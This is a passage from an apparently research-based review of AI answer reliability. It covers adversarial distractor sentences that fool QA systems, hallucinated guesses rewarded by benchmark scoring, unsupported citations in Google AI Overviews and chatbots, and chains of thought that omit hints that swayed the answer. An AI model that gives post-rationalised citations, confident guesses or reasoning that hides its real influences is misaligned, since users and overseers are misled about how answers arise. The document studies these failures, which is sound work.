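The study used SQuAD, a collection of 107,785 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia, in which each answer is a stretch of words from the paragraph. The usual score, F1, measures how much the words in a system's answer overlap with those in the correct answer, on a scale of 0 to 100. The best system at the time scored 84.7, not far below the human score of 91.2.

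Jia and Liang tested a leading system on a paragraph about how John Elway led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38. Asked which quarterback was 38 in that game, the system correctly answered "John Elway". After they added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the end of the paragraph, the system changed its answer to "Jeff Dean".

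They produced such sentences largely by program:

1. The program changed names, numbers and other key words in the question, for example turning "Super Bowl XXXIII" into "Champ Bowl XXXIV".
2. It picked a false answer of the same type as the right one, such as another person's name.
3. It combined the altered question and the false answer into a statement.
4. Paid workers corrected the grammar and threw out any sentence that contradicted the right answer.

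The table gives average F1 scores for 16 published systems and for people who answered the same kind of question. For the last column, Jia and Liang tried up to five corrected sentences on each paragraph and kept the one that lowered the score most.

| | Original paragraph | One random added sentence | Most damaging added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 systems | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

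People lost only 3.4 points with a random sentence. Much of their larger loss in the last column comes from the method, which keeps the worst of several attempts and so picks up ordinary mistakes.

On the original test, a system that understood the paragraph and one that looked for a name near relevant words would both have answered "John Elway". Jia and Liang distinguished between them by changing the input, without examining any weights. Their experiment exposed a general weakness, but users could not tell from it which earlier correct answers had relied on word matching.

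Developers replaced those 16 systems long ago, so their scores are only of historical interest. The nearest recent equivalent is the drop in GPT-5.2's accuracy when it received a plausible false passage. But that passage contradicted the right answer, whereas the sentence about Jeff Dean only resembled the question. Most users also usually want a model to follow the text it is given. The result for GPT-5.2 therefore shows that added text can still turn a right answer into a wrong one, but it is not evidence that newer models match words as the older ones did.

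### Why a guess looks like a known answer

Sometimes a model answers a question even though neither the supplied text nor its memorised knowledge contains the answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Asking repeatedly would alert a user to the problem, but a user who asked only once would see a date in the same form as a correct answer.

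Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, trace such answers to the way developers train and score models. Their account of training compares writing true statements with sorting statements into true and false. A language model can do the sorting if someone checks whether the probability it assigns to a statement exceeds a threshold. They prove that the two kinds of error are linked:

error rate in writing ≥ roughly 2 × error rate in sorting

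If a model missorts 10% of the statements in the sorting test, which contains equal numbers of true and false statements, then at least about 20% of what it writes will contain an error. This figure is approximate because the full formula includes correction terms, which are usually small.

Telling true answers from false ones is hardest for facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling rules from many examples, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. For such facts, the error rate should be at least the share that appears only once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model should get at least 20% wrong, even if every training text is accurate.

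This result describes a model after its initial training on a large body of text. Developers then train it further and could teach it to answer "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave only partial credit.

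They propose stating a confidence target, *t*, in each question and deducting *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is *p*, the average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points. A guess with a 30% chance of success then scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6 on average, so abstaining is better, while an answer with a 95% chance scores 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5.

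Their argument shows that guessing improves scores under common scoring rules, but it does not measure how many hallucinations would disappear if the rules changed. It also explains hallucination in general without examining the inside of any model, which counts against the idea that hallucination is mysterious. But a user needs to know whether a particular date is a guess, and statistics about birthdays cannot show that. Signals inside the model may help, but the user sees only the text.

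Web search reduces the problem, but a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that an audit by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, found false information in 35% of chatbots' responses on news topics, up from 18% a year earlier. In 2024 most chatbots declined many such questions, but in 2025 they answered every one. Scoring rules may have contributed to this change, but developers had also relaxed deliberate restrictions and added web search, which can bring in false information.

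### Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are answers that appear above the ordinary search results. A version of the Gemini model writes them from retrieved pages and attaches links. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, entered 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and received 7,583 Overviews. They used another language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to split the text into 98,020 claims and compare each with the pages cited in the same Overview.

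| What the cited pages contain | Share of claims | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the claim | 89.0% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Nothing about it | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS |
| A contradiction | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (the pages describe a loop around it without entering orbit) |
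| Conflicting statements | 1.4% | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* is from 2024 |

About one claim in nine was unsupported, but these claims were unevenly spread. There were none in 42% of the Overviews, while in 3% they made up more than half of the claims.

An unsupported claim may still be true. AXS may well sell the festival's tickets, but a reader who follows the links will not find confirmation there. The model may have used memorised knowledge or a page it did not cite. Google responded, NPR reported, that an Overview sometimes draws on several pages. That is only a partial answer, because Xu and colleagues compared each claim with all the cited pages they could read.

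The researchers could not read cited pages on YouTube, Facebook and similar sites, so they left them out. If those pages supported every claim they might have supported, the share of unsupported claims would fall to about 5.3%. For weather searches, the Overviews gave temperatures from Google's live weather data, and the figures on the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers fetched them. Many of the temperatures that looked wrong were probably correct when Google displayed them, but the links beside them led to pages that were not their source.

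A later audit was much less favourable than the spring study, in which the cited pages supported 95% of health claims. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,610 health questions to Google between 16 and 18 September 2026. They estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements with a citation. Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8% of all statements.

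The difference does not show that Overviews got worse over the summer. The spring study included only 74 health Overviews, from whatever people were searching for at the time, while Agnoli and colleagues used long, realistic questions written to test medical chatbots. They also credited a statement only if a page cited for it supported it, which is stricter than accepting support from any page cited in the Overview. Their automatic checker tended to be too harsh, but they corrected the 56.7% estimate for this.

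In one example, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The Overview included advice to keep the child awake, which did not appear in any of the cited pages. This is common folk advice, so the model may have learned it in training, but the parent had no way of knowing where it came from.

Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the Overviews against criteria written by physicians. The Overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy, and an Overview's accuracy was unrelated to how well its sources supported it. A badly sourced answer can still be right, and a well-sourced answer can repeat an error from the page it cites. Support still matters because it gives the reader something to check. Yet 17.6% of Overviews on the riskiest questions cited no sources, compared with 6.4% on the least risky.

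### News questions put to four assistants

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They collected the answers in late May and early June 2025, and the broadcasters' journalists evaluated 2,709 of the answers.

The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and included claims that the cited source did not support and answers with no source. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity.

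When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical segment from the station as if it were a news report. The link beside the quotation led to a video by the British newspaper *The Telegraph*, but the video contained none of the information in the answer. Users who did not recognise the segment as satire could judge the answer only by the broadcaster's reputation.

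With sourcing problems excluded, the assistants did best on stable facts. A significant problem appeared in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, compared with 47% of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll, which was still changing. An assistant that repeats a week-old toll without giving its date gives the user no reason to look for a newer one.

The broadcasters have an interest in the result, since chatbots compete with them for readers. They also asked the assistants to use their own material where possible, which few users would do. The BBC compared the results with its own earlier study, published in February 2025, and found that the share of answers with a significant problem had fallen from 51% to 37%. In October 2025 the EBU was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly, but no further round appears to have followed by the end of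 2026, so these figures are for models well over a year old.

### Chatbots against foreign propaganda

A more recent test, reported in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), had a better result. The American broadcaster and NewsGuard took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, or by actors aligned with them, and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral, and the other assumed the story was true, such as "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" when Russia had shelled it. In mid-July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude) and four search engines (Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex).

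In *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, Abu-Fadel (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time, and all six rejected the claim about the monastery. They failed to challenge a false story at all in 12 of 180 answers (7%). Of 120 first pages of search results, 18 (15%) failed because the only relevant links repeated the falsehood.

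AI summaries above the search results did worse than the links below them. Google's Overviews debunked most of the stories, but Bing's summaries failed on most of the stories where they appeared. Google objected that such questions are rare and that some of the "failed" answers contained useful context. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the 180 chatbot answers cover only 15 stories.

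Web access did not make the basis of an answer reliable. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The claim came from a video that impersonated the magazine. Meta AI mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. NPR also found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones.

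A model's success at rejecting false stories may depend on whether somebody has already fact-checked them. Abu-Fadel reports that Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers tested models on false stories with little credible coverage. The models rejected 93% of the stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76% of the others. Some corrections may also have entered the models' training data. When a chatbot debunks an old rumour, the user cannot tell whether it found a fact-check on the web or had memorised one, and a rumour that began this morning may not have been fact-checked yet.

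## Can citations and stated reasons show how an answer was reached?

Many chatbots put citations beside their statements, and most will give reasons for an answer if asked. An applicant could use either to learn whether a passport fee came from the new leaflet or from memorised knowledge, provided the citation or reason accurately reflected how the model reached its answer. But a model generates citations and reasons one token at a time, like the rest of its text, and nothing in that process guarantees this accuracy.

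### Correct citations that are not faithful

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the cited passage supports the statement. To be faithful, the passage must also have influenced the model when it produced the statement. Audits of deployed products, such as those of Google's AI Overviews, measure only correctness.

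Suppose a system answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a passage that says so. The reader sees the same text whether the system took the answer from the passage or produced it from memorised knowledge and then attached a passage that agrees with it. Wallat and colleagues call the second process post-rationalisation.

For Berlin the difference hardly matters, because the passage confirms the answer wherever the answer came from. It matters more when the retrieved passages disagree. Suppose a search for the passport fee returns four pages with the new price of €95 and one outdated page with the old price of €80. A model that had memorised the old price could answer "€80" and cite the outdated page. The citation would be correct, and an applicant who followed the link would find €80 there and feel reassured, without learning that four other pages contradict it.

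### Four words about the Joker

Because readers cannot see whether a citation is faithful, Wallat and colleagues designed a test that changes the model's input:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and adds citations.
2. The researchers copy a few words of the answer into a passage that the model did not cite for them.
3. They ask the question again and see whether the model now cites the altered passage.

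Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited a passage from an article about him. Another of the five passages it was given summarised the plot of a Batman cartoon and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of that passage, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon passage instead, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

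Wallat and colleagues ran their version on Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer with citations. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real users' questions with answers in Wikipedia. They tried three kinds of passage and counted only the cases in which the new answer repeated the copied words.

| Passage that received the copied words | How often the model then cited it |
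|---|---|
| Relevant, but not cited in the first answer | 57% |
| Already cited for something else | 55% |
| Random | 12% |

They concluded that up to 57% of citations were post-rationalised. But a model might have cited some of these passages anyway. Khan and Bhuyan added a control in which the model receives the same passages without the copied words, and they subtract one rate from the other:

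attributable rate = P(cited with the copied words) − P(cited without them)

The control makes a large difference for passages that the first answer had already cited for something else. On Natural Questions, Qwen cited all 69 such passages without the added words, since the researchers had chosen them for being cited, and 58 of them (84%) with the words. The 84% is therefore not good evidence of post-rationalisation, and nor is the 55% for Command R+.

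For passages that the first answer did not cite, the control rate is zero by design. Removing the copied words restores the original input, and the researchers ran the model without randomness, so it repeats its original answer. The table shows the results for these passages on four collections of questions.

| Collection | Source of the passages | Citations that moved | Attributable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
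| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 64 of 433 | 14.8% |
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 52 of 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 29 of 319 | 9.1% |
| RAGTruth | Other web pages | 25 of 864 | 2.9% |

The control subtracted nothing here, so the gap between 57% and 14% must come from other differences between the studies. Khan and Bhuyan used a much smaller model, required exactly one citation per sentence, and checked whether the citation for that particular statement had moved. Command R+ could cite several passages for one phrase, so it could add the altered passage and keep the original. The rate on RAGTruth was low with the same model and instructions, which is another reason not to treat any one of these figures as a fixed property of a model.

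Models that answer more accurately do not seem to cite more faithfully. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other teams had built from the same Qwen model. The teams used reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, in this case mainly correct final answers. On Natural Questions the agents' citations moved in 12.8% to 14.7% of cases, much like the original model's 14.0%. No agent clearly did better than the original model on any collection, and one did worse on RAGTruth, at 5.9%. The study could have missed improvements of less than about seven percentage points, and it gave the agents fixed passages although they had been trained to run their own searches. Still, the result is unsurprising, since the training did not penalise wrong citations.

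### What a moved citation proves

The Joker test shows that a few matching words can be enough to make the model cite a passage, but not that the original citation was unfaithful. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the article about him the first time, and cited the cartoon the second time only because its wording was closer to the answer. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that citing the cartoon could count as following instructions, since they had told the model to answer only from the passages and the copied words really were in the cartoon summary after the change. They did not check by hand how often this explanation applies.

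A citation that stays in place is not necessarily faithful either. A model could answer from memorised knowledge both times and still cite the article about Ledger as the best match. The 14% rate is therefore not an estimate of the share of unfaithful citations, which could be higher or lower. But the test does show that a citation alone is weak evidence of where an answer came from. Van Dort and Heuss (2026) reached a similar view in *How Do LLMs Cite?* by examining the internals of another small model, where citing appeared to run in parallel with answering and to depend on names shared by the question and the document.

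A more direct test is to change the fact itself, like editing the passport leaflet to say €110. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced dates and other values everywhere in the retrieved passages and asked again. If the model still gave the original value, it must have used memorised knowledge. This happened with 1.2% of claims for the smallest of six open models and 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of these memorised claims still carried a citation, about the same share as for claims taken from the passages.

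These rates also depend on details of the test, such as how far off the false date is. A mid-sized Qwen model kept to its memorised date 4.6% of the time when the false date was 2 to 5 years off, and 16.3% of the time when it was 120 to 200 years off. A model that accepts a plausible false date may still have relied on memorised knowledge when the passage agreed with that knowledge. In that case there may be no single answer to which source it used, because the passage and the memorised knowledge both raise the score of the same token.

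Abbas and colleagues found that automatic checks of whether a passage supports a claim did no better than guessing at identifying claims the model had made from memory. They conclude that such checks inherently cannot detect this failure. That is true when the passage agrees with what the model memorised. In their experiment, however, the passages no longer contained the remembered value, so a better checker, or a reader who followed the link, could have caught the mismatch. The best method they tried compares the model's probabilities for the disputed word with and without the passages. It averaged 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which they consider too inaccurate to act on.

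More encouragingly, in about a quarter of its cases the largest Qwen model's answer included both the date in the passages and the one it had memorised, with a warning that the source seemed wrong. Such an answer would help an applicant whose leaflet might be inaccurate.

### Reasoning that leaves out the hint

Before language models could produce written explanations, researchers often treated attention weights as a system's reasons. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights often disagreed with other measures of which words mattered, and that very different weights could lead to the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention counts as explanation depends on how explanation is defined, and that these alternative weights did badly on a simple test. *The elephant in the interpretability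 room* (2020) proposed that anyone who wants to know which input words mattered should use methods designed to measure that. Written explanations have since raised the same question of what counts as an explanation.

Current reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they give a final answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the experiments that first cast doubt on whether these steps show how the model reached its answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues influenced the models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned them.

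Yanda Chen and colleagues developed this into a systematic test in 2025. They inserted six types of hint into multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint had influenced the answer. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length does not indicate that the stated reasons are complete.

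Young then tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each type of hint, and all the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted it as influenced. The five types of hint in the table below produced 10,276 such cases, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the written reasoning in each case acknowledged relying on the hint. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It varied considerably with the type of hint but was only weakly related to model size.

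| What the hint claimed | Reasoning that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone found this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The hints that models acknowledged least often are the ones most like ordinary conversation. A user who writes "I thought a passport cost €80" gives such a hint without meaning to. If the chatbot then agrees, its stated reasoning may cite typical fees and never mention the user's remark.

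How faithful the reasoning appears also depends on how it is judged. The overall rate was 69.7% when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, and 82.6% under a procedure that searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models. For the professor hint, the rates were 53.9% and 97.3%. A model can mention the professor in its reasoning and then argue from something else, and a keyword search will count that as an acknowledgement. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that his more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement may explain the difference.

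A keyword search also found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that the models were instructed to choose one of four options, not to explain what had influenced their choice. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer is unlikely to learn about the hint.

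### What would have changed the answer

A user can ask what would have changed the answer instead of asking for reasons. A doctor whose system rates a patient as high-risk might ask what blood pressure would have made the rating low. The doctor can easily test the reply by entering that blood pressure in a new conversation.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on three small datasets. In one, the model had to predict from age and education whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. There were only 1,920 combinations of age and education, so the researchers could collect the model's answer for every one and find exactly where it changed. They then asked the model to alter each case so that its answer would be the opposite.

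On the income data, 97.14% of the alterations reversed the answer, averaged across the models. But most were much larger than necessary. When asked what would have made it value a house at more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 often described the largest house the data allowed, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. That answer is true, but the user learns almost nothing from it about what the model's valuation depends on. When the researchers asked for the *smallest* change that would reverse the answer, the share of alterations that reversed it on the income data fell to 36.30%. Across all three datasets, the models found a smallest sufficient change in 2.89% of cases without that request and 14.9% with it.

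The researchers read 30 samples of reasoning from one model and found no attempts to predict its own answer. The model wrote as if another system would make the decision. Explicit instructions to predict itself hardly helped.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models edit texts such as film reviews to reverse the models' own verdicts. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear link between success and a model's general ability, but they set the harder task of finding the smallest change. Kalyvas and colleagues also asked models to name the key evidence before editing. The edits then matched more closely what people had marked as important, but success rates often fell, so the explanations had become more plausible without becoming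 more faithful.

A model's account of its own condition can be just as unreliable. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four leading models an impossible task and had them rate their strain from 1 to 7 as they worked. Their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after they used a tool described as clearing "processing strain", although the tool did nothing and the task remained impossible.

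### Whether stated reasons help to predict a model

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author as the income study, gives the strongest defence of stated reasons. It objects that hint tests depend on models falling for the hints, which newer models do less often. It proposes judging an explanation by whether it helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case.

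In their experiment, a model answers a question about, say, a patient's risk of heart disease and explains its answer. Five other models then predict what it will answer for a patient who differs in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

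If the observers are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%.

This is solid evidence that stated reasons carry some information about a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that the model has any special insight into itself. The researchers also tested explanations written by other models that had given the same answer. For the leading GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the other models' explanations. Most of the benefit therefore came from a sensible account of the case, which another model could write nearly as well. The models' own explanations still produced larger gains in all five families tested, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

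Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

These results are compatible with the failures on the income data, because an explanation can correctly convey that high blood pressure raises the risk without identifying the reading at which the model's answer changes. But the gain is an average over yes-or-no decisions about people described by a few facts, and Mayne and colleagues call extending it to free text an open problem. Nobody yet knows how far a model's stated reasons would help a reader predict its next translation or summary.

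### Training for faithful explanations

If ordinary training does not reward faithful explanations, developers could reward them directly. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tried this with two models of about 8 billion parameters. They inserted a remark into each question, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", and recorded whether it changed the model's answer. Then they used reinforcement learning to reward explanations that mentioned the remark when it had changed the answer and left it out when it had not.

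The correlation between what influenced the models and what their explanations mentioned rose from almost zero before training to as much as 0.664 afterwards, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Another form of training taught the models to predict whether a remark would change their answer, but their explanations still did not mention the remark.

The improvement did not carry over well to other kinds of influence. Of the two models trained on random inserted words, one reached a correlation of only 0.178 on users' opinions, and the other showed no transfer. This is a serious limit, because developers can train only on the influences they think of. The researchers also measured each remark's influence only once, on the original model. Training may have changed which remarks influenced the answers, so they caution that part of the gain may not reflect better disclosure.

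### Judging explanations by their usefulness

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that current tests can show whether a model's explanations are faithful. A model can answer the same question differently when asked twice, and removing a comma can change its output. So when an answer changes after a fact is edited, that fact may not be the reason. Repeating each test many times would reduce this problem, but few of the studies above did so for their main results.

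They propose that, besides asking whether an explanation is faithful, researchers should ask whether it helps people make better decisions. They warn that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". Yet they also suggest that people treat a model's reasons as arguments to weigh, whatever actually produced the output. These positions are hard to combine unless the person can check the argument independently.

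A stated reason can sometimes be useful even if it doesn't show how the answer was reached. If a summariser adds that it left out two fainting cases because they were rare, a patient with heart disease learns about the fainting, even if rarity had nothing to do with the omission. A translator's note that the German word *Bank* can also mean "bench" is useful to anyone who knows whether the letter is about furniture. But if the note includes the false claim that German grammar rules out "bench", a reader who knows no German can't detect the error.

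## Does looking inside the model catch errors that outside checks miss?

A model writes its citations and stated reasons as text, so they may misreport how it reached an answer. The numbers inside the network produced the answer, and anyone who has the weights can record them. Researchers have used these numbers to catch hallucinations and have compared the results with those of outside checks, which use only a system's input and output text.

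Detecting an error does not explain it or repair its cause. Suppose a system translates "Die Bank ist neu" as "The minister arrived in Vienna on Tuesday". A program that flags this sentence detects the error. An explanation would show what in the network produced the mistranslation, and a repair would change the network so that it stopped making such errors. Detection is enough for a hospital that only wants to keep bad translations away from patients.

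### How much of a translation comes from its source

If a translation has nothing to do with the German text, the German text probably had little influence on it. Source contribution is an estimate of that influence. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, showed how to calculate it for a transformer. The steps are below, with invented numbers for the word "new" in "The bank is new":

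1. The output of an attention operation is a sum of vectors, one for each token it draws on. Suppose the output is (3, 1), made up of (2, 1) from *neu* and (1, 0) from the English word "is", which the network has just written.
2. The closer a part is to the whole, the larger its contribution. Adding up the differences between the entries gives a distance of 1 for *neu* and 3 for "is". Subtracting each distance from the size of the output, 3 + 1 = 4, leaves 3 and 1, which are shares of 75% and 25%.
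3. The network has many layers, so the calculation multiplies the shares along each path from an input token to the output, then adds up the paths. If 80% of a vector comes from a vector one layer down, and 75% of that one comes from *neu*, this path adds 60%.
4. For each output word, the shares of all the German tokens add up to the word's source contribution. The remainder belongs to the English words already written.
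5. The average over the output words is the source contribution of the whole translation. If the four words of "The bank is new" score 0.5, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6, the average is 0.55.

A program can then flag any translation with an unusually low average. The average is only an estimate, partly because the calculation leaves out the blocks of neurons in the part of the network that generates the translation.

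*HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) reports the source contribution for individual translations from English to Spanish. One correct translation scored 0.64. A garbled date stamp that was translated as a sentence about a social security bill scored 0.23. But the translation of "Bye," as "Hasta luego, amigo" scored 0.58, close to normal, although nothing in the English corresponds to *amigo*.

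### Alarms on 3,415 German sentences

*Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* was the first study to test source contribution on hallucinations that researchers had not deliberately induced. It used the 3,415 annotated German-English translations described earlier, of which 323 were hallucinations, 1,044 had less severe errors and the rest were correct. The translations came from one small transformer trained on a 2018 collection of translated text.

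A detector scores every translation, and someone has to decide how bad a score must be to raise an alarm. The researchers set each detector to catch 90% of the hallucinations and measured its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct.

| Detector | Type | Precision, fully detached output | Precision, all hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source contribution | Inside | 67.4% | 12.5% |
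| The model's own probability for its output | Inside | 31.0% | 13.9% |
| LaBSE | Outside | 70.3% | 25.9% |
| XNLI | Outside | 60.4% | 24.1% |
| COMET-QE | Outside | 6.0% | 14.2% |

LaBSE is a separate neural network that turns sentences in many languages into vectors, so that sentences with the same meaning get similar vectors. Low similarity between the source and translation vectors is a warning sign. XNLI estimates whether the source and the translation imply each other. COMET-QE, a quality estimation system, did badly because its training data contained few translations as poor as these.

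Source contribution detected fully detached output much better than the model's own probability did. It gave about one false alarm for every two correct ones, while the probability gave more than two false alarms for every correct one. LaBSE did slightly better than source contribution.

Source contribution was close to useless for detecting all hallucinations together. To catch 90% of the 323 cases, it had to flag about 2,300 of the 3,415 translations, a precision of 12.5%. Flagging every translation would have given 9.5%. LaBSE caught the same share by flagging only about 1,100. The averaging in step 5 is probably the cause. If 17 words of a translation score 0.6 and three invented ones score 0.2, the average is still 0.54.

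Source contribution also failed to separate ordinary mistakes from correct translations, because both had similar scores. If a system translates "Hold the kidney medicine" as an instruction to keep taking it, the translation is wrong but still based on the source, so its source contribution would probably look normal.

These results count against the claim that people can make a system safe only by understanding how it works. LaBSE is as opaque as the translator it checks, but researchers could measure how many hallucinations it caught without understanding either network. On this test, it did at least as well as looking inside the translator. A hospital choosing one detector for German and English would have little reason to insist on an interpretable one.

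The same study used the scores to replace bad output. The researchers had the system produce several alternative translations by switching off random parts of the network, then kept the one with the best score. They tested this on 200 sentences, 55% of which had originally come out as hallucinations. Choosing by source contribution or by COMET-QE cut the number of hallucinations by a factor of about 2.5 to 3, and choosing by LaBSE left slightly fewer. This gives the reader a better translation but doesn't change the network, which will make the same error the next time it is given that input.

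### Hallucinations with plenty of source contribution

A translation model can hallucinate even when it draws on the source as much as usual. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, provoked hallucinations by adding spelling mistakes, odd capital letters or a stray word to English sentences. In one case, a few typos in a passage about American Republicans abroad led to a Chinese sentence about administrators deleting comments. They collected 2,200 such cases and found that source contribution was slightly higher in the hallucinations than in the translations of the clean sentences.

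The hallucinations had a different pattern of influence. In a normal translation, the most influential source word changes as the output proceeds, so that *Bank* matters most for "bank" and *neu* for "new". In a hallucination, the same few source words, often at the beginning of the sentence, had the most influence throughout the output.

The two studies do not flatly contradict each other, because they measured source contribution by different methods and one of them used provoked hallucinations. But an engineer who relied on low source-contribution scores to detect hallucinations, as the simple account suggests, would have missed the provoked cases.

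Xu and colleagues then trained a tiny detector, with fewer than 400 parameters, to recognise the static pattern. They tested it on 831 natural translations that bilingual annotators had labelled, 300 of them as hallucinations. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect detection.

| Detector | Type | German to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern of source contribution | Inside | 0.91 | 0.97 |
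| LASER | Outside | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| XLM-R | Outside | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| COMET-QE | Outside | 0.82 | 0.89 |

This is the best result here for looking inside the model, but the comparison leaves out LaBSE. LASER, which works similarly, did much worse than LaBSE on the 3,415 German sentences. XLM-R failed on German because the researchers had trained it on artificial errors in news text and then tested it on European legislation. The detector that uses the model's internals still worked despite the same change of subject.

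The inside and outside detectors also made different mistakes, so Xu and colleagues combined them. They translated 10,000 news sentences into Chinese, where hallucinations should be rare, and checked each detector's 20 most suspicious cases by hand. Real hallucinations made up 45% of these cases for both the inside detector and XLM-R, and 35% for LASER. When the inside detector and LASER both had to raise an alarm, 89% of the alarms were right, but there were only nine of them. Requiring the inside detector and XLM-R to agree gave 12 alarms, of which 83% were right. Requiring agreement makes an alarm more reliable but misses hallucinations that only one detector can catch.

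### Languages that the outside checks handle badly

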